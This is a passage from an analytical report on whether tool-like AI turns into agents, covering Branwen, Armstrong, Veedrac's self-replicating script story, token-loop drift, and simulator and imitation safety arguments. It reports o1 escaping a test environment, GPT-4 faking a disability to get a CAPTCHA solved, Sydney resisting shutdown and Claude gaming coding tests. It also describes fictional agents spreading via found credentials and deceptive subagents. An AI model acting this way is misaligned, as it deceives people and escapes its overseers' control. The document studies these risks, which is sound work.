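Branwen also used Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps, against his argument. Google Maps only displays routes, but millions of drivers follow them, which changes the traffic, and data about the traffic then go back into the program. Google presumably also tests variations on its users to increase use and advertising revenue. Branwen called this arrangement a "secret agent". The label fits only if the results control what the program does next, which Branwen assumed. If they do, the program acts through the drivers who follow its routes, even though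 only displaying routes was supposed to make it a tool.

### The superset proof

Branwen offered a short proof that agents can never be worse. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, and then it is a tool. Where acting doesn't help, it can match the tool, and where acting does help, it can do better. Write *T* for all the ways a tool could behave, *G* for all the ways an agent could behave, and *J* for how well a way of behaving scores. Since *G* contains everything in *T*,

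max over *G* of *J* ≥ max over *T* of *J*

This is correct, as it would be for any two sets where one contains the other. But it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers get only what they can find through training. A larger set takes more searching and contains more bad behaviour as well as more good. The inequality also allows a tie, as Branwen acknowledged.

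Branwen attached two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. A commuter's choice of road illustrates the second condition. The usual road takes 60 minutes, and an untried one takes either 50 or 90, with equal chances. The first trip on the new road takes 70 minutes on average, 10 more than usual. Afterwards the commuter uses whichever road is faster, which takes 55 minutes on average, 5 fewer than usual. Trying the new road therefore saves time on average only if the commuter makes more than three trips in all. An agent that explores when too little time is left to benefit will do worse than a tool that never explores.

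The score can also differ from what the owner wants. In the seaside example, letting the program do anything online raised its best score from 5 to 8, just as the proof guarantees, because the new options included paying for travel with a stranger's bank card. The proof applies only to *J*. If *J* left out the cost of supervising the agent, or the damage when it goes wrong, a firm that counted those costs might rationally prefer the tool. Eric Drexler, a researcher who in 2019 described a future of many specialised AI services, expected narrow tools to outcompete agents on economic grounds despite the advantages of agency.

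The proof shows that an agent can be built without giving up any ability. Showing that people will build one requires the economic argument, and showing that it will work well requires evidence about training.

### Armstrong's variant

Branwen argues that people turn tools into agents because agents are useful. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong had suggested that a tool's own answers might also lead people to do this. He imagined a tool that must find the best plan for some goal using only its owner's resources. These include money, energy, influence and the tool itself, which may be the most powerful of these. For almost any goal, the best plan would therefore be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal".

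Running Karnofsky's program in a loop is one of the actions on its list, and a good predictor will forecast that it works well. The report might recommend this indirectly, by suggesting that the software be copied into another design, or by leading the owner to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which has much the same effect.

One reader objected that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent must be an agent already. The objection is right if an agent is anything that can search for plans, but then Google Maps is an agent too, and the word no longer captures the distinction Karnofsky cared about. If an agent has to carry plans out, the tool isn't one until somebody follows its advice. The objection does count against saying that the tool "wants" the change, because the tool reports whichever option scores highest, whether that is a bus route or a plan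 for its own conversion.

Another reader proposed telling the tool to do some limited task and stop. A tool that turned itself into a permanent agent would then be disobeying the instruction to stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only the tool's own activity, so the tool can print a plan for building an agent and then stop, as instructed. The reader was not persuaded, and answered that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells.

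That comparison works because Google Maps can only put roads in its answer. Armstrong's argument depends on a tool that can consider any plan, including plans about its own software. He said he could easily construct a toy case in which the best plan was to turn the tool into an agent, but that the real question was how far the toy case generalised. A third reader asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool gradually more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea".

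### How the forecast turned out

In 2012, Karnofsky wrote that tool-AGI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". In April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, contributors to two forums discussed whether that forecast was holding up. Chatbots could pass law school admission tests but did little unless someone typed a question. This surprised JP Addison, who had expected such general ability to require agency. Addison thought both camps had been fairly wrong, but that agents would probably still come.

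Others in the discussion of *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* found this less puzzling. Oliver Habryka pointed out that the models predict human text and that humans are quite agentic. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. Addison replied that evaluators had to coax GPT-4 into showing even rudimentary agency. On the other forum, a contributor thought Branwen's prediction was "winning out in the end", because people were turning language models into agents as fast as they could.

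Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, would admit to having been very wrong if the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete by 2028, unable to take long series of actions without people or to learn as they went. This wouldn't count if the reason was that people had coordinated to hold agents back. Leading models already take long series of actions by themselves, so Kokotajlo can't be proved wrong in this way unless the field goes backwards.

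By 2025 Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares treated the matter as largely settled. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains two separate arguments. One is Branwen's economic argument with newer evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Google, Microsoft and xAI were promoting agents to customers and investors.

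The other argument is about training. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that developers can't ensure that a model stays a docile tool, because they grow AIs rather than design them. They also hold that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Their examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test, and GPT-4, which claimed to have a vision impairment to get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites). In both cases, the model found a method that nobody had described to it. But the CAPTCHA episode is poor evidence of spontaneous drive, because it came from the same evaluations in which, according to Addison, GPT-4 needed coaxing.

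Usage figures for 2026 clearly show that agents have spread. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared the use of two OpenAI products, the chatbot ChatGPT and Codex, an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes documents. Weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold between January and June. Codex had displaced ChatGPT much more among some users than others.

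| Group, June 2026 | Share of active users who used Codex within 28 days | Codex's share of the text generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% |
| Business customers | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| Individual customers | under 1% | 16.5% |

The two columns differ so much because an agent generates far more text than a chatbot, both per task and per user. Judging by the text column, agents seem to dominate business use, but the user column shows that most business users still only chat. The products also overlap, since about 22% of exchanges with ChatGPT used an outside tool, such as a web search, compared with 60% for Codex.

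Data from outside OpenAI support the same conclusion. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from about 70 suppliers, sorts its traffic by behaviour, such as how often tools run and how quickly one request follows another. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on these data, agents overtook people in tokens used on 6 February 2026 and were using about five times as many by 10 August. However, nearly 70% of the tokens in an average agent request repeat material the system has already processed.

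People are also giving agents larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more, and by May 2026, 25.6% did. Long unattended runs remain unusual. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, the company's coding agent typically worked for about 45 seconds at a stretch. The cutoff for the longest one in a thousand stretches rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026.

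Chatbot use has kept growing. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts visits to six chatbots at 76 billion in September 2026, up 37% in a year. Branwen correctly predicted that people would build agents and pay for them. The stronger prediction, that agents would drive out tools, has come true inside a company that makes agents but only partly elsewhere.

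Amdahl's law also applies in the workplace. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) interprets another figure from the study to mean that agents spend 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person. On that reading, an infinitely fast agent would shorten a session by only a fifth, while removing the waits would make it five times as fast. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead describes the 80% as a share of delays, which would make the gain from removing the waits smaller.

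Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents. At OpenAI, more than a quarter of staff ran five or more agents at once at some point in a single week. Running agents in parallel partly avoids Amdahl's limit, since one agent can work while another waits. But it also leaves a person less attention for each agent, so they can remain formally in charge while checking a shrinking share of the work.

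It is harder to show that competition caused the change. Wilmers and colleagues found that the same employees produced more as they took up new AI tools. This is the advantage Branwen predicted, but the models were also improving over the same period. OpenAI held training sessions to encourage its staff to use Codex and placed no limit on their use. Johnston and colleagues noted that groups with access to the same models used them very differently, and thought that access to files, managers' expectations and ways of reviewing the work explained much of the gap. None of these studies tracked whether firms that refused to use agents lost business.

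The record strongly supports the part of premise 5 that says people will build loops because acting systems are worth more to them. It can't support premise 6, the claim about unwanted ends, because an agent that did exactly what its user meant would sell at least as well as one that didn't. A contributor to the 2023 discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* suggested that getting a looped language model to follow its user's intent was, with some caveats, about as hard as stating that intent in plain English. Competition would favour agents that follow intent wherever customers can see the difference. It offers much less protection against faults that customers don't notice, such as the tendency of the coding model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write programs that passed their tests without solving the problem.

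## The claim that a good enough answering system will propose the loop itself

People might also build a loop because a predictor recommended one. Armstrong's tool recommended a loop after considering every possible plan, which no real system can do. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Veedrac tells a story in which a language model recommends one after two short questions. The model's builder had tried to leave out everything that could make it dangerous.

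### The model in the story

The model only predicts text, but its intuition is better than that of any human who has ever lived. Its builder has read the arguments about AI risk and trusts in six limitations:

- It has no wants. It answers as well as it can, but it has no side goal of becoming better at answering, because training never rewarded it for gathering resources.
- It has no memory and makes no long plans. Each pass through the network does about as much as a person can think in ten seconds.
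- It can't build on its own discoveries. It starts from the same knowledge every time, so people can still check its ideas.
- It isn't grounded in the real world. It has no conception of itself as a particular system, and it continues fiction as readily as fact.
- Its knowledge has gaps. It doesn't know the date, or who it is working for, so any detailed plan would get things wrong.
- It isn't robust. It is a pile of special tricks and memorised facts, with no general method of reasoning that more computation could scale up.

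A commenter thought the limit on memory was weaker than it looked, because a model can pass information to its future self by writing it into the text it will read next. Veedrac replied that the model would also have to actually do this, and that almost nothing in its training text would have encouraged it. That was a fair answer about a base model in 2022, but developers have since trained models such as o1 to write out long reasoning and build on it, so leading models no longer have this limitation.

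### The script

The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a shell script, a short program for the command line. The script does the following:

1. Store the command that queries the model under a short name.
2. Store an introduction to put in front of every query. It explains that the query is part of a script to get the most paperclips by tomorrow, and it shows how to query the model again.
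3. Ask the model for ideas to try, one per line.
4. Take the ideas one at a time.
5. For each idea, ask the model for code that implements it, and run that code immediately.

Nobody reads the code before it runs. Because the introduction shows how to query the model, the code for any idea can start more copies of the model, which can list more ideas.

Veedrac argues that the model needs no hidden motive to write this. It only has to recognise that language models can turn simple ideas into working programs, and that a helpful assistant would know this. Only the prompt identifies the model as a language model, and the model makes up the name of the command for querying itself.

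Veedrac calls the script an agent, but it doesn't yet meet this report's definition of an optimizer. It tries every idea on the list and never counts the paperclips, so the results can't affect what it does next. The printed script also has a bug. Step 5 misspells the name under which step 4 stored the idea, so every query would request code to implement a blank suggestion.

In the story's main ending, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac accepts that this counts in favour of systems that aren't agents, since an intelligent agent trying to get the code run would be harder to refuse.

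### From the script to a tree of programs

Veedrac then considers what might happen if the user did run it. The code might crash, order paperclips a dozen times over, or send thousands of emails. In the version that ends badly, one copy of the model infers from its prompt that it belongs to a system that should be coordinated but isn't. It suggests telling later copies how much time is left. The original script is fixed, so the copy has to write a new version of the whole script that does this.

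Copies started by the new version suggest improvements of their own. The programs spread to other machines, using access commands found in the command history. Many branches duplicate each other's work, until one starts saving its results in a database and has the model summarise and criticise them. That branch becomes better organised than the rest and shuts them down, keeping a record of their programs.

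Veedrac's thesis is that this system is "not evolving inside the model, it is evolving around the model". The collection of prompts and programs that call the model changes, while the model's weights stay fixed and it gains no wants.

The title sums up the other half of the thesis. Veedrac argues that the danger comes from "optimality", meaning how close something comes to being the best answer. Agents are only the means, and they appear because setting one up is often an effective way to answer a hard question. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it recommends calling another model. If the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the model helps invent self-replicating machines that could kill everyone if somebody sent them the wrong instructions.

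Veedrac's model outputs the script without searching for a plan, and Yudkowsky had thought the danger lay in that search. The model outputs the script because training has already selected it for giving good answers, and the script is a good answer.

The story depends on five steps, and some are much easier to accept than others.

| Step | How strong an assumption | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model suggests a script that calls a model | Modest | This is ordinary programming, and the model only has to know that it is possible |
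| Somebody runs the script | Modest | Users of coding agents already let models run commands |
| Errors don't build up as copies start copies | Strong in 2022, less so now | It depends on how reliably the model writes code |
| The branches become coordinated | Strong | A copy has to notice the problem and fix it without being asked |
| One branch wins and still pursues paperclips | Strong | The branch that is best at shutting down others may not be the best at getting paperclips |

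Commenters on Veedrac's story questioned Veedrac about coordination and the winning branch. One asked why a model with no conception of itself would think about its role in an agent. Veedrac answered that a prompt could describe the whole tree of programs and ask which task would best advance the goal. The model could continue such a prompt sensibly without believing it. This explains how a copy would respond to the prompt, but an earlier copy would still have to write it.

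Another commenter asked how a branch could shut down its siblings. Veedrac replied that the branches all run on the same system with the same permissions, so any branch can stop any other. This is true of a carelessly secured machine, but not if each branch runs in its own sealed environment.

Even with shared permissions, the contest between branches selects for programs that keep running, not specifically for ones that make paperclips. A branch that quickly shut down the others would win even if it had miscopied the goal.

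### Whether agency and optimization can be separated

One reader summarised the essay as claiming that agency is "orthogonal" to optimization power, meaning that a system can have any amount of one with any amount of the other. Veedrac called this a reasonable takeaway. On this view, a dog is an agent but isn't dangerous, and a nuclear weapon is highly optimized but isn't an agent.

Another commenter called the claim clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms, because a system has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. The commenter agreed that an oracle and an agent differ by one line of code in the limit of extreme ability, but thought that reasoning from this limit causes confusion about realistic systems.

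Veedrac replied that the model in the story produces each action when it is needed, given what has happened so far, rather than making a complete plan in advance. Veedrac counts the ability to think of a good next action as optimization power, and counts carrying it out, or wanting it carried out, as agency.

This reply preserves the distinction between optimization power and agency but leaves very little that is unique to agency. If recovering from surprises is part of optimization power, then a capable model already has nearly everything that makes an agent effective, and a few lines of script can supply the rest. The commenter's point still holds for training. As Branwen argued, systems learn which actions work partly by acting, so developers who improve either optimization power or agency tend to improve the other.

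In a further exchange about whether highly optimized outputs are dangerous in themselves, a reader pointed out that measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom produces only a harmless number. Veedrac agreed, and explained that the measurement is safe because it comes from a very narrow domain. The best output from a broad domain, such as all the programs that would get the measurement made, could be dangerous. This is close to the earlier conclusion that the danger depends mostly on how open the set of actions is.

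### Agency from long sampling

Veedrac's story depends on a script, but *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it* suggests that the token loop alone might be enough. It claims that small tendencies in a model's output feed back through the text until a single goal-directed character controls everything the model writes.

The post grants that this wouldn't happen in the same way with an ideal predictor. Such a predictor would keep an exact probability for every world that could have produced the text so far. Write P(*w*) for the probability of world *w*, and suppose that a program draws the next token *x* using the predictor's own probabilities. After the predictor takes the new token into account, the average probability of *w* is

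sum over all tokens *x* of P(*x*) × P(*w* | *x*) = P(*w*)

The average doesn't move, so sampling for longer doesn't favour worlds run by schemers over any others.

Real models make small systematic errors, and pretraining doesn't penalise the way these build up, because the model predicts text from its training data and never continues its own. The post's example is a model that mentions green objects slightly too often. When its own output is fed back to it, the model may treat the extra green as unusual and mention green less. Or it may treat it as a sign that the author loves green, mention it even more, and end up writing about nothing else.

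A simple formula shows the difference. Let *d* be how far the text has drifted, *b* the new push at each step, and *a* the share of the existing drift that carries over:

next *d* = *a* × *d* + *b*

If *a* is less than 1, the drift levels off at *b* / (1 − *a*). With *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.9, it never exceeds 10. With *a* = 1.1, it passes 100 after 26 steps and keeps growing.

The post warns that agency could behave like green. To predict a text well, a model has to represent the characters who might be producing it. Some characters may happen to produce words that make the model give more weight to similar characters at the next step. Their share of the text would then grow, as in natural selection, even if none of them intended it. A character who understood the situation could do this deliberately, say by announcing that the next two thousand pages will be its inner monologue. Share of the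 text would act as the score, providing the selection that a bare token loop otherwise lacks.

The post presents all this as intuition and leaves open how realistic the threat is. Models may be unable to represent characters smarter than people, or the text may become so unlike human writing that the process breaks down. One reader found the idea plausible but mostly irrelevant, because people will deliberately run a smart model as an agent long before anyone accidentally runs one long enough for this to happen.

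### What models do when they talk to themselves

The best test would be to run base models for a very long time from many ordinary prompts. The results would support the claim if the characters became steadily more goal-directed and more aware of being generated, especially with more capable models, and would count against it if the text settled into something else or the drift levelled off. The nearest existing experiments connect two copies of a chatbot and let them talk.

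These experiments strongly support the idea that small tendencies build up. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), Anthropic reported that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then dissolved into symbols. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander attributed this to a slight bias that grows each time the model builds on its own output. Similarly, when people had ChatGPT copy an image hundreds of times, each time from the previous copy, small distortions grew into grotesque caricature.

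This tendency can also persist when a model is told to resist it. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026) describes 30-turn conversations between copies of many different models. Copies of GPT-5.2 kept drifting into designing systems and procedures. When the experimenter forbade this in the prompt, they chatted normally at first, but by turn 22 they had built another decision procedure.

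There is much less evidence that the drift leads towards agency. Most of the conversations in the same experiments ended in repetition, long farewells or silence. In one, a Claude Sonnet model talking to xAI's Grok recognised that the two were stuck in a pattern. The long-sampling argument depends on this kind of awareness, but Sonnet used it to suggest stopping, and the conversation faded out.

How the conversations ended also depended on training. At one point in the instruction training of OLMo, an open model, every conversation got stuck in word-for-word repetition. Early in its reinforcement learning, the model discussed physics and gene editing. Later in that stage, four of five conversations ended in calm near-silence. A general tendency for agents to take over the text would not explain these changes.

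Other studies found drift that levels off. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and found that each model settled into its own style. When copies of a model discussed a topic without assigned sides, their opinions stabilised rather than simply becoming more extreme. When different models debated, one could pull another towards its own habits. Claude Haiku's partners, for example, began to comment on the conversation itself, as Haiku does. *Drift No More?* (2025) treats drift in long conversations as a process with an equilibrium level, which developers can estimate and influence, for example with reminders.

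However, these conversations are short, and the models are mostly chatbots with extensive later training. Their tendency to become incoherent may also be temporary. Two outside summaries describe the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the more capable model Claude Mythos Preview. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* reports that Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, and that the most common topic varied by model. It was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72%, and uncertainty for Mythos Preview. According to *Section 7*, 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in loops that were still coherent. The long-sampling argument requires text that stays coherent, so stronger models will be a better test of it than older ones were.

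### Agents that start further agents

People wrote programs similar to Veedrac's script themselves, without waiting for a model to suggest them, starting with hobby projects such as AutoGPT in 2023. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a closely related system. It stores a long document outside the model and shows the model only basic facts about it, such as its length. The model then writes code that cuts the document into pieces and calls a language model on each piece, often inside a loop. It reads part of the results, writes more code and continues until it has an answer.

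As in Veedrac's story, one short piece of code written by a model can start many further calls. A reader of the story had wondered whether developers would train models not to write code that calls a model. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small model on 1,000 examples of this behaviour, and its performance as a recursive system improved by a median of 28% across four tasks.

Their results also bear on whether errors build up. One test requires a model to label and count nearly every entry in a long text. GPT-5 scored 36% when it could write code but not call other models, and between 56% and 58% with one to three levels of calls. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, improved from 43.5% to 48% with one level, but scored only 26% with two and 32% with three. It often made syntax errors, which carried over to the calls below when there were extra levels. So whether a tree of calls helps or harms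 depends on the model, and Veedrac's assumption about errors has become more reasonable as models have become better programmers.

The main difference is how the copies relate to one another. Zhang and colleagues designed the loop, told the model how to use it and allowed at most three levels. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design in which the running copy sees only its own part of the problem and returns only an answer to the copy that called it. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the whole computation produces no result if any of these calls fails to finish, and the experiments also limit the number of steps. A copy in such a system has no rival copies to inspect or shut down, and it cannot rewrite the program that started it. Coding agents that run commands on a user's computer are closer to the story, because their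 permissions may let them inspect or shut down other copies and rewrite the program that started them.

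## The claim that looped language models borrow their goals from human text

In Veedrac's story, the user supplies the goal of getting paperclips, and the loop turns a model with no goals into a system that pursues it. Other writers give the loop a smaller role. They think a language model acts in a goal-directed way whenever it continues text as someone with goals would, and that a loop only gives this imitated person tools, time and feedback. On this view, a looped model books the seaside weekend because a competent travel agent would. If it pays with a stranger's bank card, the text probably now resembles a story about a thief, and the remedy is to change the character the model is imitating rather than the score.

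### Why predicting text involves modelling aims

Language models learn from what people wrote, without a direct record of what they were thinking. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that the models can still learn to represent the writers' beliefs and aims, because these help predict the next word. Andreas uses a standard picture of agency in which people form intentions based on their beliefs about how the world is and their desires about how it should be, and then act. Writing is one such action, so a large collection of text records many people's actions but leaves out most of their reasons.

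A predictor that works out the missing reasons will predict better. With *g* for an aim that the author might have,

P(next words | text) = sum over all aims *g* of P(*g* | text) × P(next words | *g*, text)

Suppose half of all travel writers want to save money and recommend the bus 90% of the time, while the other half want comfort and recommend it 20% of the time. Before reading anything, a predictor should put the chance of a bus recommendation at 55%. Then the text mentions a night in a hostel, which 80% of the thrifty writers would mention but only 10% of the others. The chance that the writer is thrifty rises from 50% to 89%, and the chance of a bus recommendation rises to 82%. A predictor that ignored the hostel would stay at 55% and make worse predictions.

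This shows why training should favour models that track aims, but not that real networks do it. Andreas tested the idea on a small scale by training a small network on 10,000 articles from an invented encyclopedia, each written by a single unnamed author. A third of the authors believed one set of facts, a third believed another set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Early in an article, the network's internal state revealed the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for one type, the network wrote statements from that type's beliefs 89% of the time. The network as a whole did not represent one consistent set of beliefs, but it could write as any of the three types of author.

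The encyclopedia experiment tested beliefs rather than aims. For aims, Andreas cites a 2022 test by Lin and colleagues, in which language models answered questions that are usually answered wrongly on the internet. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. With a prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who wanted to tell the truth and had thought carefully, 58% were true. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, the figure fell below 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the improvement came from suggesting an author with a different aim. The models were weak by today's standards, and 42% of their answers were still wrong with the Professor Smith prompt.

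### Simulators and role play

If a network can write as any author in its training text, it seems odd to ask what goals the network itself has. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed that a language model is a "simulator" and the characters in its text are "simulacra". Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a general and an ant but have the goals of neither.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed the idea for chatbots. In their account, the simulator, which is the base model together with the token loop and an interface, has no goals, and a chatbot's threats or pleas are "role-play all the way down". They add that the model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on, whereas an actor would settle on one in advance.

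Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object doesn't pick one unless it writes its choice down. It keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones and, at the end, names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. They think a chatbot's character works in the same way, so a user can steer the chatbot, deliberately or not, into a role its designers never intended.

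Shanahan and colleagues warn that role play can do harm. A chatbot with access to email and a bank account can send real money while playing a swindler. They also note that stories about an AI attacking people to save itself are common in the training text. A base model with internet access and a prompt that casts it as such an AI might act the story out. They accept that a loop can make a predictor dangerous, but they attribute the goal to the character the model plays rather than to the loop.

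Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argued in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that trusting a model's multi-step reasoning means trusting whoever the model is predicting, which could change from one token to the next. They especially feared that a model might predict the output of a malign AI without its users realising. The problem is harder to control in a loop, because web pages and error messages keep entering the text and each gives the model new evidence about who is writing. The borrowed goal might not be human, since the model can also imitate AIs, real or fictional.

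All of this applies most directly to base models, because later training changes how models predict. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that chat models predicted ordinary text consistently worse than the base models they came from, even after researchers retrained them to predict it. So chat models were no longer simply imitating their training text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this account, chatbot users mostly interact with this character, and its traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

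### What the view predicts

If looped models borrow their goals, those goals should resemble ones that people or fictional characters have. Someone asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and started its private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training rewarded an interest in paperclips, but making paperclips is the standard example of an AI's goal in stories about AI takeover. Another Claude model, according to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, told staff that it would deliver their snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Saying this didn't help get the snacks delivered, but it is easy to explain if the model was drawing on human shopkeepers.

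If this view is right, a looped model's ability should also be close to that of the people it imitates. AlphaGo fits this well. Copying human moves alone left it weaker than the best human players, and it needed self-play and search to overtake them. But even without selection, a looped language model might achieve things that no individual has. It is trained on more text than any person could read, so it can combine a chemist's knowledge with a lawyer's, and the loop can give the imitated person the equivalent of a thousand years to think.

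A third expectation is that a borrowed goal should change when the text starts to suggest a different character, whereas an optimizer with a fixed score should keep pursuing that score when the tone changes. A looped travel agent might become careless after reading a page of angry messages from its user, even though its instructions and the scoring rule are the same. Imitated goals are less dangerous in one respect, because a character that keeps changing is bad at long schemes, but they are also harder to rely on, because a helpful character can disappear for the same reason.

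### The safety case for imitation

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, makes the most confident argument that imitation is safe. They consider an advanced system that developers train only to imitate people. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then let everyone die. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation, easy to tell apart from a person. Training pushes the system towards behaviour that is hard to tell apart from a person's, so anyone who expects an imitator to cause extinction must explain very carefully how the training fails.

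Most of the accounts examined involve a subagent, a part of the network that has its own goals and takes over the output. Yudkowsky gives one reason to expect such a part. Good prediction requires deciding what to attend to, so a network may contain a part that makes those decisions in pursuit of accuracy. That part might then discover that controlling the world would help it predict.

Cohen and Hutter answer that a subagent can choose actions only if it has some model of their effects. The simplest such model covers only the calculation of one prediction. It accounts for everything the subagent has experienced, because none of the subagent's past choices had a visible effect outside the computer before the calculation ended. To plan a takeover, the subagent would need a more complicated model in which its choices also change the world, and it has no evidence for that addition. Cohen and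 Hutter consider the objection that a good imitator must understand the Earth, which contains the computer. They reply that the complicated part of the model is what would follow if the computer did something else, which the subagent cannot work out just from knowing what the computer did.

A more worrying subagent would behave well during training in order to survive, then pursue its own aims. This scenario is adapted from Hubinger and others (2019). Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a subagent could protect itself. During training, its only useful work would be to approve the output of the part of the network that imitates, which they consider trivial. Each training step adjusts the weights to improve prediction, so training would tend to repurpose the subagent's weights. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built and on whether the subagent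 and the imitating part share weights.

Yudkowsky had pointed out that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but they note that a plan computed inside the network is only a set of numbers in memory. A plan to send emails has no effect until somebody sends them. This reply can still apply when a scaffold sends the emails, because the scaffold carries out what the model finally writes, not every plan the network computed on the way. If the final text is still a good imitation of a person, the loop does roughly what that person would have done at the keyboard.

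So the argument still holds for an imitator in a simple act-and-observe loop, as long as the imitation stays good. That is harder in a loop, because an imitator's small errors can lead it into situations that no person in its data faced. Cohen and Hutter also limit their conclusion to systems that developers train to be human-like. They contrast these with reinforcement-learning agents and other long-term planners, which developers train "to be as competent as possible". They think a sufficiently competent planner of that kind would probably be lethal under plausible conditions, and they want regulators to restrict it. A loop that scores plans and keeps the best belongs with the planners they consider dangerous, even if every plan comes from an imitator.

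### Branwen's opposite reading

Branwen starts from the same facts and concludes that language models are full of agency. In forum comments, he has described them as reinforcement-learning agents trained offline on data that come entirely from agents. Offline training means that a system learns from recorded behaviour instead of its own attempts. Someone who learns chess by copying thousands of recorded games picks up the habit of trying to win without ever being rewarded for winning. On this reading, a model's agency comes from its training data and not from the loop. Branwen's evidence includes models that write plans without being asked. He also notes that within weeks of OpenAI releasing its language model to outside programmers in 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous.

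Calling this reinforcement learning stretches the term. A pure imitator copies bad moves as often as people make them, while reinforcement learning from recorded data uses the results to favour good moves. An imitator also favours good moves when the text includes results and the user asks for a good result. If a prompt introduces a plan as one of the best 5% ever submitted, an accurate predictor will continue with the kind of plan that reaches the top 5%. It is still imitating, but it is imitating a group that somebody has selected by score.

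In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Sergey Levine suggests another arrangement. He says a language model really provides a way to predict human behaviour, which would be very useful to a reinforcement-learning system that has to deal with people. The language model would forecast how a customer will answer, much as WebDreamer's simulator forecasts how a page will change. The goal would then come from the reinforcement-learning system, and the training text would be used only for the forecasts. A predictor therefore brings human aims into a loop if it writes the actions, but very few if it only predicts their effects.

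### How selection wears imitation away

Many loops use a model to write the actions and a score to choose among them. Suppose that out of every thousand people who plan the seaside weekend, 700 would take the train, 299 would take the bus, and one would take the train and pay with a stranger's bank card. The scores are the earlier ones: 4 for the train, 5 for the bus and 8 for the theft. A perfect imitator, asked once, takes the train 70% of the time. Now a program asks it for *n* plans and keeps the one that scores highest. If a plan has probability *p* in a single draft, the chance that it appears at least once is

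1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Plans drafted | Train | Bus | Stranger's bank card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 96.2% | 1.0% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 36.8% | 63.2% |

With ten drafts, selection finds the cheaper trip, as the user would want. With a thousand, the most likely result is a theft that 999 people in a thousand would not commit. The imitator is the same in every row, and it writes only what some person would write. The probability of theft rises almost in proportion to the number of drafts at first, then levels off towards certainty. By then the thief's motives are only the source of one draft, which is carried out because of its score.

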